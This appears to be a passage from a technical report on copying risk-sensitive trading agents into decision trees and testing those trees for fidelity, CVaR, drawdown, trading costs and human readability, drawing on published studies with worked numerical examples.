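Here π_E gives the teacher's probabilities. The first term penalises expensive errors, and the second, weighted by η, penalises any difference from the teacher. Dispoto and colleagues derive this form from a lower bound on the student's performance, but the bound is too loose to guarantee good performance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the student's and teacher's probabilities differ by a total of 0.1 in some state, the second part of the bound alone allows a shortfall of 4,950.

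In a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of them equivalent, adding the advantage raised the average score and made scores vary less than plain copying did. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, plain copying was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues also tested EXPLAIN on order-book data. At each step the agent could hold one unit of an asset, hold nothing or sell one unit short, and it earned the next price change on its position. The teacher was not a neural network but a set of boosted decision trees, a large collection of small trees whose outputs add up. Because trading was free, they trained it only to predict the immediate reward. The student was a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its weights revealed a simple rule based on the sizes at the best prices:

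- buy if the bid size is larger than the ask size;
- sell short if the ask size is larger.

The rule makes sense, since buyers wanting more shares than sellers are offering suggests that the price will rise. It is a good example of distillation producing something a trader can check, which the importance scores of the teacher's inputs had not revealed. But the test is weak evidence for copying a risk-sensitive execution agent, because the teacher was risk-neutral and Dispoto and colleagues say only that the rule is profitable without transaction costs. With a real spread, a strategy that reverses its position whenever the larger side changes could lose money on most trades. Dispoto and colleagues describe the student's profits as satisfactory and chart them beside the teacher's, but they don't include a plain copy for comparison, so the trading test doesn't show that the advantage term helped.

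Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, applies a similar idea to an actual decision tree. It chooses splits and leaf actions to minimise the total advantage lost, plus a penalty for each disagreement with the teacher. One of its four versions had the best score in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size, although the researchers tried five penalties for some versions and kept the best. Using only the teacher's games, Dpic did about as well as VIPER on Pong, and the states it visited were more like the teacher's.

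If the penalty for differing from a risk-sensitive teacher is too high, it cancels the effect of the teacher's risk aversion. In the single-leaf example with β = 0.5, waiting loses 2,429 and differs from the teacher's choice 200 times, while aggressive orders lose 980 and differ 9,800 times. A penalty above 0.15 basis points per mismatch therefore makes waiting look better again.

### One split or a staircase

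The rule that EXPLAIN found takes one split if the tree's inputs include the imbalance (bid size minus ask size). The split tests whether the imbalance is above zero. If the inputs include only the two sizes, no single split can express the rule, because each split compares one input with a fixed number. The tree then has to approximate the diagonal boundary between the two actions with horizontal and vertical steps.

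Suppose both sizes can be any whole number from 1 to n, and the agent sells when they are equal. An exact tree could begin like this:

- If the bid size is 1, sell.
- If the bid size is above 1:
  - with an ask size of 1, buy;
  - with an ask size above 1, repeat both tests with 2 in place of 1, and so on.

An exact staircase needs 2n − 1 leaves, the minimum for any exact tree, which is 19 for sizes up to 10 and 199 for sizes up to 100. A shorter staircase is approximate. If the two sizes are independent and evenly spread over the same range, a staircase with four equal steps has eight leaves and gives the wrong action in about 6% of states. Most of these errors occur where the sizes are nearly equal and following the rule gains little, which is another reason to weight errors by their cost.

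The same problem affects execution. A seller is behind schedule when it has too many shares left for the time remaining. The tree can test for this with a single split on shares per remaining minute, but if shares and minutes are separate inputs, it needs a staircase of splits that a reader may not recognize as one idea. Adding every possible ratio and difference as an input would slow the search and make splits on chance patterns more likely. A practical approach is to fit a linear student first, look for inputs with large weights of opposite sign, and give the tree their difference.

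### Training the tree directly

If the tree itself will trade, its trading performance matters more than how closely it copies the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees trained to copy an expert perform poorly when a tree approximates that expert badly. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPOT* that a small tree may use its few leaves to copy complicated decisions that hardly affect the reward, when a simpler policy that the expert never uses would have earned more.

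*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces DTPO, which trains a tree without a neural network to copy. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, the tree acts for 10,000 steps, and a neural network used only during training helps estimate whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. DTPO raises the target probabilities of the better actions, lowers those of the worse ones and fits a new tree to these targets. It keeps the new tree only if the training objective improves. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best tree it found, with each leaf set to choose its most probable action.

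Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves and three training runs per task. VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven, though some of the differences were small. These five show the pattern, with higher scores better:

| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER's tree | DTPO's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a dangerous 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 |
| Catch an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
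| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Cross a frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Balance a pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |

On the first two tasks, the teacher had failed to learn, so it had no good policy to copy. Tic-tac-toe shows the problem that Xiong and colleagues describe, since the teacher was almost perfect but a 16-leaf tree could not represent its policy. On the last two tasks, DTPO failed to find the good behaviour the teacher had learned. With 128 leaves, the two methods performed about equally well overall. Copying is therefore the better choice when the firm has a good teacher that a small tree can imitate. Direct training is worth trying when the teacher is poor or the copy performs much worse than the teacher, but it cannot explain an existing network, because the resulting tree may follow a completely different policy.

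When the number of states is finite and the transition probabilities are known, a computer can search for the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), an earlier paper by Vos and Verwer, does this with a method named OMDT. The paper argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, don't achieve the best balance of size and performance. OMDT puts all the states and the whole tree into one large optimisation problem, which becomes slow to solve as the number of states grows.

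SPOT works in rounds. In each round, it fixes the current estimate of each state's value, finds the best tree under that estimate, and recalculates the values under the new tree. To find that tree, it groups the possible trees, calculates the best result each group could achieve, and discards groups that cannot beat the best tree so far. Xiong and colleagues prove that the rounds lead to the optimal policy if a tree of the chosen size can express it, but small trees often cannot.

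SPOT did better than OMDT on five of nine problems and worse on four. The problems had 256 to 7,958 states, and the comparison used a one-hour limit and a tree depth of three. When SPOT started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five problems, tied on one and did worse on three against OMDT run for the full hour. The largest reported gain, 1,202%, is a rise from 0.05 to 0.64 on a normalised scale. On the problem with the next-largest gain, 506%, both scores were below 0.003. SPOT is therefore useful as a second attempt after OMDT, but not a clear replacement for it.

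This approach could suit an agent like Vyetrenko and Xu's. If the exact tree for their 48 states had 30 leaves, a firm could estimate the transition probabilities from the simulator and search for the best tree with eight leaves. The approach is unsuitable for a network with ten continuous inputs, because even coarse bins would produce too many states.

DTPO and SPOT both maximise expected reward, and a risk-averse objective can't simply be substituted for it. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) studies the kind of gradual improvement that DTPO uses, but applies a nested risk measure such as CVaR at each step. Its bound on the distance from the best policy has extra terms that vanish for expected reward and grow as the CVaR covers a smaller share of outcomes. Training can stop at a policy far from the best because no small change appears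 to help. A firm that already has a good risk-sensitive network therefore has an additional reason to copy it into a tree first.

### Regions instead of branches

The methods described so far suit agents that choose among a few actions. When an agent chooses a quantity, such as how many shares to sell, a tree with one fixed number in each leaf needs many leaves to describe a gradual change. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses a set of linear formulas instead. The method places reference points among the possible states, and each state uses the formula of the nearest point. It starts with one point and adds more where the teacher's critic, the network that estimates its Q-values, gives the student's actions a low value.

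They compared this with adding points at random, in 20 runs on each of four control tasks:

| Task | Teacher's score | Critic-guided: score | Critic-guided: regions | Random: score | Random: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Drive out of a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| Land a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| Walk on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

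The critic reduced the number of regions by 44% to 68% with similar scores on the first three tasks. On the walking task, the student lost more than a quarter of the teacher's score. Deproost and colleagues did not compare their method with VIPER or any other tree.

The method selects states with a low Q-value, whereas VIPER selects states with a large gap between Q-values. Selecting by low Q-value has a drawback for trading. Every action has a low value in a stressed market, so the method may add regions there even if the student already chooses the same actions as the teacher. The tree becomes more detailed in dangerous markets, but not necessarily where the student makes wrong decisions.

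The regions are also harder to read than a tree. A trader can easily check whether the spread is above one tick, but finding the nearest of 56 reference points means calculating distances across all the inputs at once, and the result depends on how the firm scales shares against seconds. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries may be too complex to give any insight. The method is a reasonable choice for an agent that sets order sizes and needs only a few regions, but a tree is easier to check when the agent chooses between passive and aggressive orders.

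## Testing whether the tree keeps the agent's behaviour and its risk

A firm that has copied a risk-sensitive agent into a tree needs to know whether the tree still avoids the large losses that the agent avoids. The share of matching decisions is a poor guide to this. Of the 10,000 orders in the previous section, 200 fall in stressed markets, where the agent trades at once for 5 basis points. If an order in a calm market costs 1 basis point and the tree always waits, the tree matches the agent on all 9,800 calm orders. The two then agree 98% of the time, even though they differ on every order in a stressed market.

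In a stressed market, waiting costs nothing four times out of five and 40 basis points otherwise. About 40 of the tree's orders therefore cost 40 basis points and 160 cost nothing. The average costs are:

teacher: (9,800 × 1 + 200 × 5) / 10,000 = 1.08

tree: (9,800 × 1 + 40 × 40 + 160 × 0) / 10,000 = 1.14

The worst 1% consists of 100 orders. For the teacher, all of them cost 5 basis points, so its CVaR is 5. For the tree, they are the 40 expensive orders and 60 calm ones:

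(40 × 40 + 60 × 1) / 100 = 16.6

The average cost rises by about 6%, while the CVaR more than triples.

| Cost in basis points | Teacher | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| CVaR, worst 2.5% | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5.0 | 16.6 |

The damage looks smaller when measured over the worst 5% of orders, because most of those orders come from calm markets. The firm should choose what share of the worst orders to measure before the test, and make it no larger than the share of all orders that fall in stressed markets, which is 2% here.

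### Counting matching actions

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of test states in which the tree and the teacher choose the same action:

F = matching states / all test states

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity this way. F means little until the firm compares it with p, the share of states in which the teacher takes its commonest action, because a tree with a single leaf already scores p. A rescaled version makes the comparison easy:

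K = (F − p) / (1 − p)

K is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a tree that does no better than always choosing the most common action. In the example, F and p are both 98%, so K is 0 and the tree fails. If the teacher only ever takes one action, K is undefined and F is uninformative. *ReShap* (2026) reports this problem in two video games, where one network's recorded play contained only one action.

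Very common states can also make a good copy score poorly. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) compared a simple formula for trading profits with a full optimisation. On most days both gave a profit near zero, so the fit over all days was misleadingly low. On days with active trading, the correlation was 0.83.

The firm should then recalculate F on the states the tree reaches when it trades by itself, with the teacher labelling each state. Suppose an order takes 60 steps and the tree disagrees with the teacher in 1% of the states where it is on schedule. After its first mistake, it stays behind schedule and disagrees half the time. F is then 99% on the teacher's states but 87% on the tree's own. A large drop means that the tree needs more training data from the states it reaches after its own mistakes, which DAgger and VIPER collect.

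A tree like Vyetrenko and Xu's is simpler to test, because the firm can compare it with every row of the Q-table. Any difference is a programming error.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Dispoto and colleagues point out that buying or not buying an asset makes little difference to profit most of the time, so a copy mainly has to be right at the few moments when prices move a lot. A weighted measure takes this into account by dividing VIPER's loss by VIPER's weight w(s), both from the previous section:

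F_w = 1 − Σ [V(s) − Q(s, π(s))] / Σ w(s)

With risk-neutral values, the weights in the example add up to 600 for stressed markets and 980 for calm ones. The tree loses all 600, so F_w is 980 / 1,580, or 62%. With the values of a teacher trained at β = 0.5, the stressed weight rises to 2,429 and F_w falls to 29%.

Weighting also changes the baseline. A tree that always sends aggressive orders would have an F of 2% but an F_w of 71% at β = 0.5. A tree fails this test if it scores no better than always taking the best single action. The weights are only as accurate as the teacher's Q-values, so the firm should check some of the largest gaps by simulation.

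### Letting the tree trade

The return gap is the average difference in cost when the tree trades instead of the teacher:

G = (1/n) Σ (tree's cost − teacher's cost)

The sum runs over n orders. Both policies should trade in the same simulated markets so that differences between markets cancel out. In the example, G is 0.06 basis points. Its standard error is about 0.02 with 10,000 independent orders but 0.07 with 1,000, so a test with 1,000 orders could easily miss the gap. The tree fails if G is larger than the firm is willing to pay for a readable policy.

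*ORCAID* (2026), which copies agents that control continuous quantities, instead divides the copy's total reward by the teacher's. Ratios are awkward in trading because profits can be close to zero. A tree that earns 0.5 basis points less than its teacher scores 50% if the teacher earns 1 basis point, but −4,900% if the teacher earns 0.01.

A tree can even do better than its teacher on average, as one did in the SILVER study's video-game tests. With a risk-sensitive teacher this is not necessarily good news. Suppose that waiting in a stressed market loses 40 basis points only one time in ten. The teacher with β = 0.5 would still trade at once. The tree's average cost would be 1.06, slightly better than the teacher's 1.08, but its CVaR over the worst 1% would be 8.8 instead of 5. The firm therefore needs a separate limit for the rise in CVaR:

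ΔCVaR = tree's CVaR − teacher's CVaR

In the original example this is 11.6 basis points.

CVaR for single orders ignores when the losses happen. The largest drawdown does not. It is the biggest fall in cumulative profit W from an earlier peak:

D = max over t of (highest W up to time t − W at time t)

Suppose the firm guarantees its clients a cost of 1.5 basis points and keeps or pays the difference. Each order is worth $1 million, so a basis point is $100. The 200 stressed orders come in five crashes of 40, with long calm periods in between. The teacher loses 3.5 basis points on each stressed order, and its largest drawdown is $14,000. If eight of the tree's 40 expensive orders occur in each crash, its largest drawdown is at most $30,800. If all 40 occur in the same crash, the drawdown is $154,000. Both cases have the same average cost and single-order CVaR, but the second is more realistic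 because a long fall in price makes every waiting order more expensive at once. The tree fails if its drawdown exceeds the teacher's by more than the firm can absorb. The firm should also calculate the CVaR of daily totals.

Standard deviation cannot replace the drawdown either. González Cortés, Onieva and colleagues, in *Portfolio construction using explainable reinforcement learning*, tested several portfolios of French shares. Two had the same standard deviation of daily returns, 1.47%, but their largest drawdowns were 39% and 45%.

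### Order sizes and trading costs

If the agent chooses a quantity, exact matches are too rare to count. *ORCAID* uses the mean squared error instead:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (tree's quantity − teacher's quantity)²

Even small errors can cause problems if their direction keeps changing. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copied a network that balances a pendulum into a tree. The tree's forces closely matched the network's when both received the same recorded states. But when the tree controlled the pendulum, it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions, while the network made fine adjustments.

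A trading tree that behaves like this incurs trading costs with every switch. Suppose the teacher keeps half of a portfolio in one share, while the tree alternates daily between 40% and 60%. The average position is the same and the MSE is only 0.01, but the tree trades a fifth of the portfolio every day. At a commission of 0.1%, this costs about 5% of the portfolio over 250 trading days. At the 0.5% that González Cortés and colleagues charged, it costs about 25%. The return gap must include commissions, the spread and market impact, and the firm should also compare how much the two policies trade. A tree that trades far more than its teacher has failed, even if their returns match before costs.

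### Agreement by regime and by leaf

The simplest way to find the fault in the example is to calculate F separately for each regime, which gives 100% in calm markets and 0% in stressed ones. A firm should look at the lowest figure, not the average across regimes.

It should also calculate F for each leaf, because people read each leaf as a rule. Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, propose judging a tree by its worst leaf:

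A = lowest share of correct states in any leaf

In one comparison, two trees had similar overall accuracy on the same data, but their worst leaves differed sharply. The worst leaf of the tree grown with CART was right in only 57.1% of new cases, compared with 86.5% for the tree trained to make its worst leaf as accurate as possible.

Their training method uses an optimisation program to choose all of the tree's splits together instead of one at a time. They limited trees to a depth of four and required at least 50 training cases in each leaf. Across a set of standard classification problems, the worst leaf was on average 7 percentage points more accurate than with CART, and 18 points more accurate on one problem. However, the tree's overall accuracy was lower than CART's on data about criminal reoffending. Each run took up to eight hours on eight processor cores, although the method already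 did better than CART after one hour. None of the problems involved copying a trained agent.

Maximising the accuracy of the worst leaf can make the tree worse when the teacher is risk-sensitive. The tree that always waits has one leaf, which is right in 98% of cases, so it scores 98% on this measure despite getting every stressed state wrong. Suppose the best available split, on volatility, puts 190 stressed and 60 calm states in a leaf that sends aggressive orders. The other leaf waits and contains the remaining 9,740 calm and 10 stressed states. Overall agreement rises to 99.3%, and the tree now handles 95% of the stressed states correctly. But the aggressive leaf is right in only 190 of its 250 cases, or 76%, so a program that maximises worst-leaf accuracy would reject the split and keep the tree that waits in every crash.

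Weighting each state by the loss a mistake there would cause solves this. With the weights for β = 0.5, the best single-leaf tree always sends aggressive orders and scores 71%. After the split, the weighted scores of the two leaves are 99.7% and 89%, so the program makes the split.

Nemecek and colleagues also describe an optional step that puts a more complex model in each leaf to improve overall accuracy. With this step, the final model agreed with the simple tree in only 62% of cases on average. If a firm traded with such a model, the simple tree would not describe many of the firm's orders.

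### When the test contains few crises

The firm should fit the tree on the earliest data, choose its size on a later period and test it on the latest. A random split would put neighbouring seconds of the same order in both the fitting and the test data, making the tree look better than it is. If an input covers the past 60 days, a gap of 60 days between the periods prevents them from sharing prices. If the orders are simulated, the same rule applies to the recorded days the simulator uses.

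If the latest period has no crisis in it, the firm can leave out one past crash at a time, fit the tree to the rest of the data and test it on the missing crash. This shows whether the tree's rule for stressed markets works in more than one crash. It does not show how the tree would have done at the time, because the fitting data include later events.

Even so, the evidence will be thin. If a tree matches its teacher in all n independent stressed cases, the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

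1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 1.5% for 200 cases and 14% for 20. But if the 200 cases come from five crashes, and the tree tends to be right or wrong throughout a crash, n is closer to 5 and the limit is 45%.

CVaR estimates have the same weakness. Suppose a test of 1,000 orders includes 20 in stressed markets, and waiting has an independent 20% chance of failing for each of those. There is a 7% chance that at most one of the 20 fails, in which case the tree appears to have a lower CVaR than the teacher. If there are instead 200 stressed orders spread over five crashes, and waiting has a 20% chance of failing for all the orders in a given crash, the chance that it never fails in the test is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The tree's measured average cost is then 0.98 basis points and its measured CVaR is 1, both lower than the teacher's.

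Error bars should come from resampling whole crashes, not single orders. With only two or three crashes, even these error bars are unreliable, and simulating crashes of different lengths and depths is more informative than reporting the estimate more precisely. Agreement between the tree and the agent in stressed markets is also easier to measure than CVaR, because it does not depend on whether waiting orders filled.

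### Refitting the tree

A firm should also fit the tree several times to new samples of the same teacher's decisions. If the trees prescribe different actions, the rules in any one of them depend partly on chance.

Comparing the splits is not enough. The invented tree in the first section tests the spread and then the number of shares left. A tree that tests the shares first can give the same action in every state, yet a reader might conclude from one that the spread matters most and from the other that the shares do. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that trees with equivalent predictions can reach them in different ways. The better measure is how often the refitted trees choose the same action:

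R = average share of matching actions over all pairs of trees

R should be broken down by regime, like F. If ten refitted trees all wait in calm markets, but in stressed markets five wait and five send aggressive orders, R could be 98.9% overall but 44% in stressed markets. The new samples should again leave out whole crashes. If the action in stressed markets changes when one crash is missing, the firm needs more data on stressed markets. Choosing the best-looking of the ten trees would only hide the problem.

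When the actions agree but the splits differ, the tree is safe to trade with, though its top split may not be the main factor in the teacher's decisions.

### Trees fitted to agents that trade Dow Jones shares

In the University of Malta master's thesis *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, Portelli (2026) fitted trees to four neural-network agents that traded the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index once a day. The agents trained on data from January 2009 to June 2020, and the test ran from July 2020 to June 2021. Each agent is named below after the standard algorithm that trained it.

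Each day an agent chose a number between −1 and 1 for each of the 30 shares, with negative numbers meaning sell. Portelli averaged the 30 numbers and rounded the result to −1, 0 or 1, which gave the labels sell, hold and buy. The trees predict these labels from market indicators such as momentum and turbulence, an index of unusual price moves. The K column was calculated for this report from Portelli's figures.

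| Agent | Depth | Leaves | Fidelity | Commonest label | K | Fidelity, rising market | Fidelity, sideways market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 4 | 14 | 48.6% | 33.9% | 0.22 | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| PPO | 4 | 12 | 56.2% | 35.5% | 0.32 | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| DDPG | 4 | 13 | 58.2% | 34.7% | 0.36 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TD3 | 5 | 15 | 57.0% | 45.4% | 0.21 | 60.0% | 55.9% |

All four trees do better than always choosing the most common label, but they are wrong on 42% to 51% of days. Accounting for that baseline also changes the ranking. TD3's tree has the second-highest fidelity but the lowest K, because that agent sold on 45% of days and held on only 17%, while the other agents' three labels were almost equally common. With 251 test days, each fidelity figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points even if the days are independent, so the differences between PPO, DDPG and TD3 could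 be due to chance.

The true figures may be lower, because the trees seem to have been scored on the same data used to fit them. The thesis gives identical shares of buy, hold and sell for both sets. Portelli also fitted a simpler model, a logistic regression, to earlier days and scored it on later ones. It matched 44% to 54% of the labels, fewer than the tree matched for every agent. The trees may have scored higher because they are better models, or because they were scored on the days used to fit them.

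The regime figures cover 240 days. For A2C they imply at least 124 matches, but the overall figure implies only 122 in all 251 days, so at least one of the A2C figures must be wrong. There is no figure for falling markets, which were rare in the test period, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trees keep the agents' behaviour in a crisis.

The labels also leave out most of what the agents did. An agent that buys 15 shares as heavily as it can and sells the other 15 equally heavily has an average of 0, which counts as holding. A tree could match every label without showing which shares the agent traded or how much. The trees therefore could not replace the agents, and the thesis reports no return gap, CVaR or drawdown for them. This matters most for PPO, whose largest drawdown was 22.7%, against 7.6% to 8.8% for the others. Turbulence is by far the most important input in PPO's tree,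 but the tree cannot show which trades led to that loss.

The agents were barely risk-sensitive in any case. During training, Portelli divided each day's return by 1 + 0.05σ, where σ is the standard deviation of recent returns. If daily returns vary by about 1%, the divisor is 1.0005, which changes almost nothing. It also shrinks losses as well as gains, so it does not penalise a loss in a volatile market more heavily. (The thesis also tested explanations on people, which is a matter for the next section.)

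### Other explained trading agents

Most other studies of this kind explain a trading agent without fitting a tree. González Cortés and colleagues built an attention layer into a network that divides money among ten French shares. The layer gives each input a weight. The weights show, for example, that the 14-day average price was important for Airbus shares, but they don't show at what price the agent buys or sells. Because the layer is part of the agent, there is no separate copy to test for fidelity.

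With the layer, the agent returned 66.7% in the test period with a largest drawdown of 31%, compared with 59.1% and 39% for the same network without it. Holding equal amounts of all ten shares returned 62.6% with a drawdown of 35%. The training objective was risk-neutral, so it did not reward the agent for a smaller drawdown. With only one result for each portfolio, it is unclear whether another training run would reduce the drawdown again.

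De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, estimate how much each input contributed to a portfolio agent's decision. They found only four earlier studies that explain such agents, and describe none that fits a tree to a trained agent. One of the four, Guan and Liu's *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2021), compares agents with a linear model given the actual future returns. Finadium's *Portfolio construction through deep reinforcement learning and interpretable AI* describes AlphaPortfolio, which its developers approximate with simpler models such as polynomials. A polynomial, like a tree, produces decisions of its own, so a firm could test it in the same way for fidelity, return gap and CVaR. Those tests do not apply to a list of input contributions, because it does not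 produce trading decisions.

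## How small a tree must be to be understood

A tree can pass all the tests in the previous section and still be useless to the people who have to approve it, because nobody can take in a thousand rules. These people also need the tree for different tasks. The easiest is to follow one decision, which a trader does by checking the current state against the tree's conditions until they reach an action. It is harder to predict, without tracing every condition, what the agent will do in a new state, such as when the spread suddenly doubles. The hardest task is to understand the whole strategy well enough to state in a few sentences when the agent pays the spread, when it waits and where it could lose a lot of money.

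Saulières similarly separates methods that explain a single action from methods that explain a whole policy. He counts trees as explanations of the policy, since a reader can find the reason for any one action in the tree.

Size affects these tasks very differently. In a binary tree where every path has the same length, each extra level doubles the number of leaves, so a tree of depth d has 2ᵈ leaves.

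| Depth | Tests for one decision | Leaves | Time to read them all, at 10 seconds a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 80 seconds |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | Almost 3 hours |

Growing a tree from 32 leaves to 1,024 only doubles the work of following one decision. But a validator who wants to know every situation in which the agent sends a market order has to check all 1,024 leaves and then work out what the ones that send market orders have in common. Tracing one order through a large tree therefore does not show that anyone understands the strategy.

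### Measuring readability without people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure the policy instead. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied trained networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including linear rules, trees and small networks. The tasks were standard control problems, simulated robots and video games.

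The time a computer took to choose an action approximated the effort of following one of a policy's decisions, and the program's size in bytes approximated the effort of reading the whole policy. Before these measurements, every policy was rewritten as plain code that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score however many parameters they had.

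Trees ran faster than networks, but a small network could be shorter than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of readability and reward came from a small network for landing a spacecraft and from a tree for Pong, so no type of policy was best on every task. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how quickly a good policy ran. None of the small policies could solve a game with 180 inputs.

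These measures make it easy to compare thousands of policies, but neither shows how well a person can predict what the agent will do in a new state. Computing time also makes formulas seem easier to understand than they are, because a computer multiplies two decimals almost as fast as it compares them, while most people are much slower at multiplying.

### Cutting down a tree of 1,024 leaves

Ringer and Tokic let their first trees have up to 1,024 leaves and then made them smaller. The starting trees were often much larger than necessary, because the fitting program kept adding leaves even on the simple task of balancing a pole. They compared three ways of pruning:

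- Depth pruning replaces everything below a chosen level with leaves that give the majority action.
- Impurity pruning turns a branch into a leaf if one action dominates the states that reach it, as measured by Gini impurity.
- Adaptive pruning runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the nodes with the fewest, as long as the average reward stays high enough.

After each cut, the program also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which shortens the tree without changing any decision. This step could have shortened Portelli's tree for the TD3 agent, where one test on a momentum indicator leads to "buy" whatever the answer.

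Ringer and Tokic ran the policy again after each cut to measure its reward. In adaptive pruning, the new tree has to reach a minimum:

R_min = min[max(R_last − Δ, Φ), R_base − Δ]

R_base is the average reward of the original tree and R_last that of the latest accepted one. Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is a floor. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 140. The first smaller tree must score at least 190. If it scores 192, the next one needs only 182, so the reward can slide down to 140 in small steps. If a group of cuts fails, the program splits the group in half and tries each half, until it finds the nodes that it cannot remove. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix combines the limits differently and would let the reward fall below the floor, so a firm should use the formula above.)

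Adaptive pruning worked best on most tasks. On the pole-balancing task, it cut the tree to six leaves without losing performance. The results were much less regular when the task was to land a spacecraft with continuous engine control:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread (±) | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 887 | 226.9 | 96.2 | 86.2% |
| 769 | 230.6 | 110.2 | 87.6% |
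| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, but removing one more leaf took away most of that advantage. Some of this may be chance. If the spreads are standard deviations between landings, the difference between the 126-leaf and 32-leaf trees is about 2.5 standard errors with 100 landings per tree, but only about 1.1 with 20. The run also produced many trees, so the best result among the small ones was probably due in small part to luck.

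On harder tasks, most of the loss in reward came before any pruning. With up to 1,024 leaves, the tree controlling a simulated two-legged walker scored 1,815 against the network's 3,917, with a spread of 1,061 against 401. On the simulated running task described earlier, the tree lost 44% of the network's reward. Trees of this size were therefore still too small to copy these networks well, though they were already too large for anyone to read.

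### Why rare branches matter in trading

Adaptive pruning treats rarely visited branches as less important. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some of these branches are crucial, so they check the reward. For a risk-sensitive trading agent, checking the average reward is not enough, because the rarely visited branches may be the ones that handle a crisis.

In the previous section's example, a branch for the 200 stressed orders out of 10,000 would be among the first candidates for removal because it is rarely visited. Replacing it with waiting raises the average cost by only about 6%, so a rule that allows a 10% loss per step would permit the cut, even though CVaR over the worst 1% of orders more than triples. If the test runs include no stressed markets, the branch is never visited, and removing it doesn't change anything the program measures.

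The other two methods have the same problem. A group with 9,800 waiting orders and 200 aggressive ones has a Gini impurity of only 1 − 0.98² − 0.02² = 0.039, so impurity pruning would probably merge it into one leaf that always waits. Depth pruning removes the crisis rule if the test for stress is near the bottom of the tree.

In the landing results, going from 887 to 769 leaves raised the average reward slightly but increased the spread by 15%. A rule based on the average alone would favor the smaller tree despite the added risk.

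A better method would rank branches by the total loss from removing them, which is the number of visits multiplied by the loss per mistake. In the same example, it would remove a branch for the 980 calm orders that are short of time before the branch for stressed markets, even though the calm branch has almost five times as many visits. The program should also reject any cut that raises CVaR beyond a set limit, measured on simulated markets that include plenty of stress.

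### What people can do with a tree

The largest experiment here found that people predicted an agent's actions better with a tree but preferred text. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person watched four short clips and chose the car's next actions from five options, then repeated the task with an explanation of the policy. The explanation was a tree of depth three, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a program, depending on the group, and its content was the same in every format.

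People with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the paragraph, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text, after adjustment for their earlier answers. But people rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. The tree's advantage over the simplified text was smaller for people with less computing experience, so the format that suits a firm's programmers may not suit its compliance staff.

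*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar split for another kind of summary, lists of rules about how several agents divide their tasks. The lists helped people answer questions correctly, but people only slightly preferred them to flowcharts.

Following a tree is easier than predicting an agent, but people still make mistakes. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, asked people to find an agent's next move in a maze using a tree shown on the screen. The small trees had four or five leaves and the large ones nine or ten. Of 87 people, 36 failed the practice questions and were excluded. The 51 who passed chose the right move 83% to 90% of the time. Tree size made no clear difference to their accuracy or, after correction for multiple tests, their speed.

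The same study tested trees that described only how the agent differed from a policy people had already memorised. These were never significantly faster or easier to use, even when they were smaller. A bank may therefore not save its reviewers any effort by describing a new agent as "the same as our old strategy, except when..."

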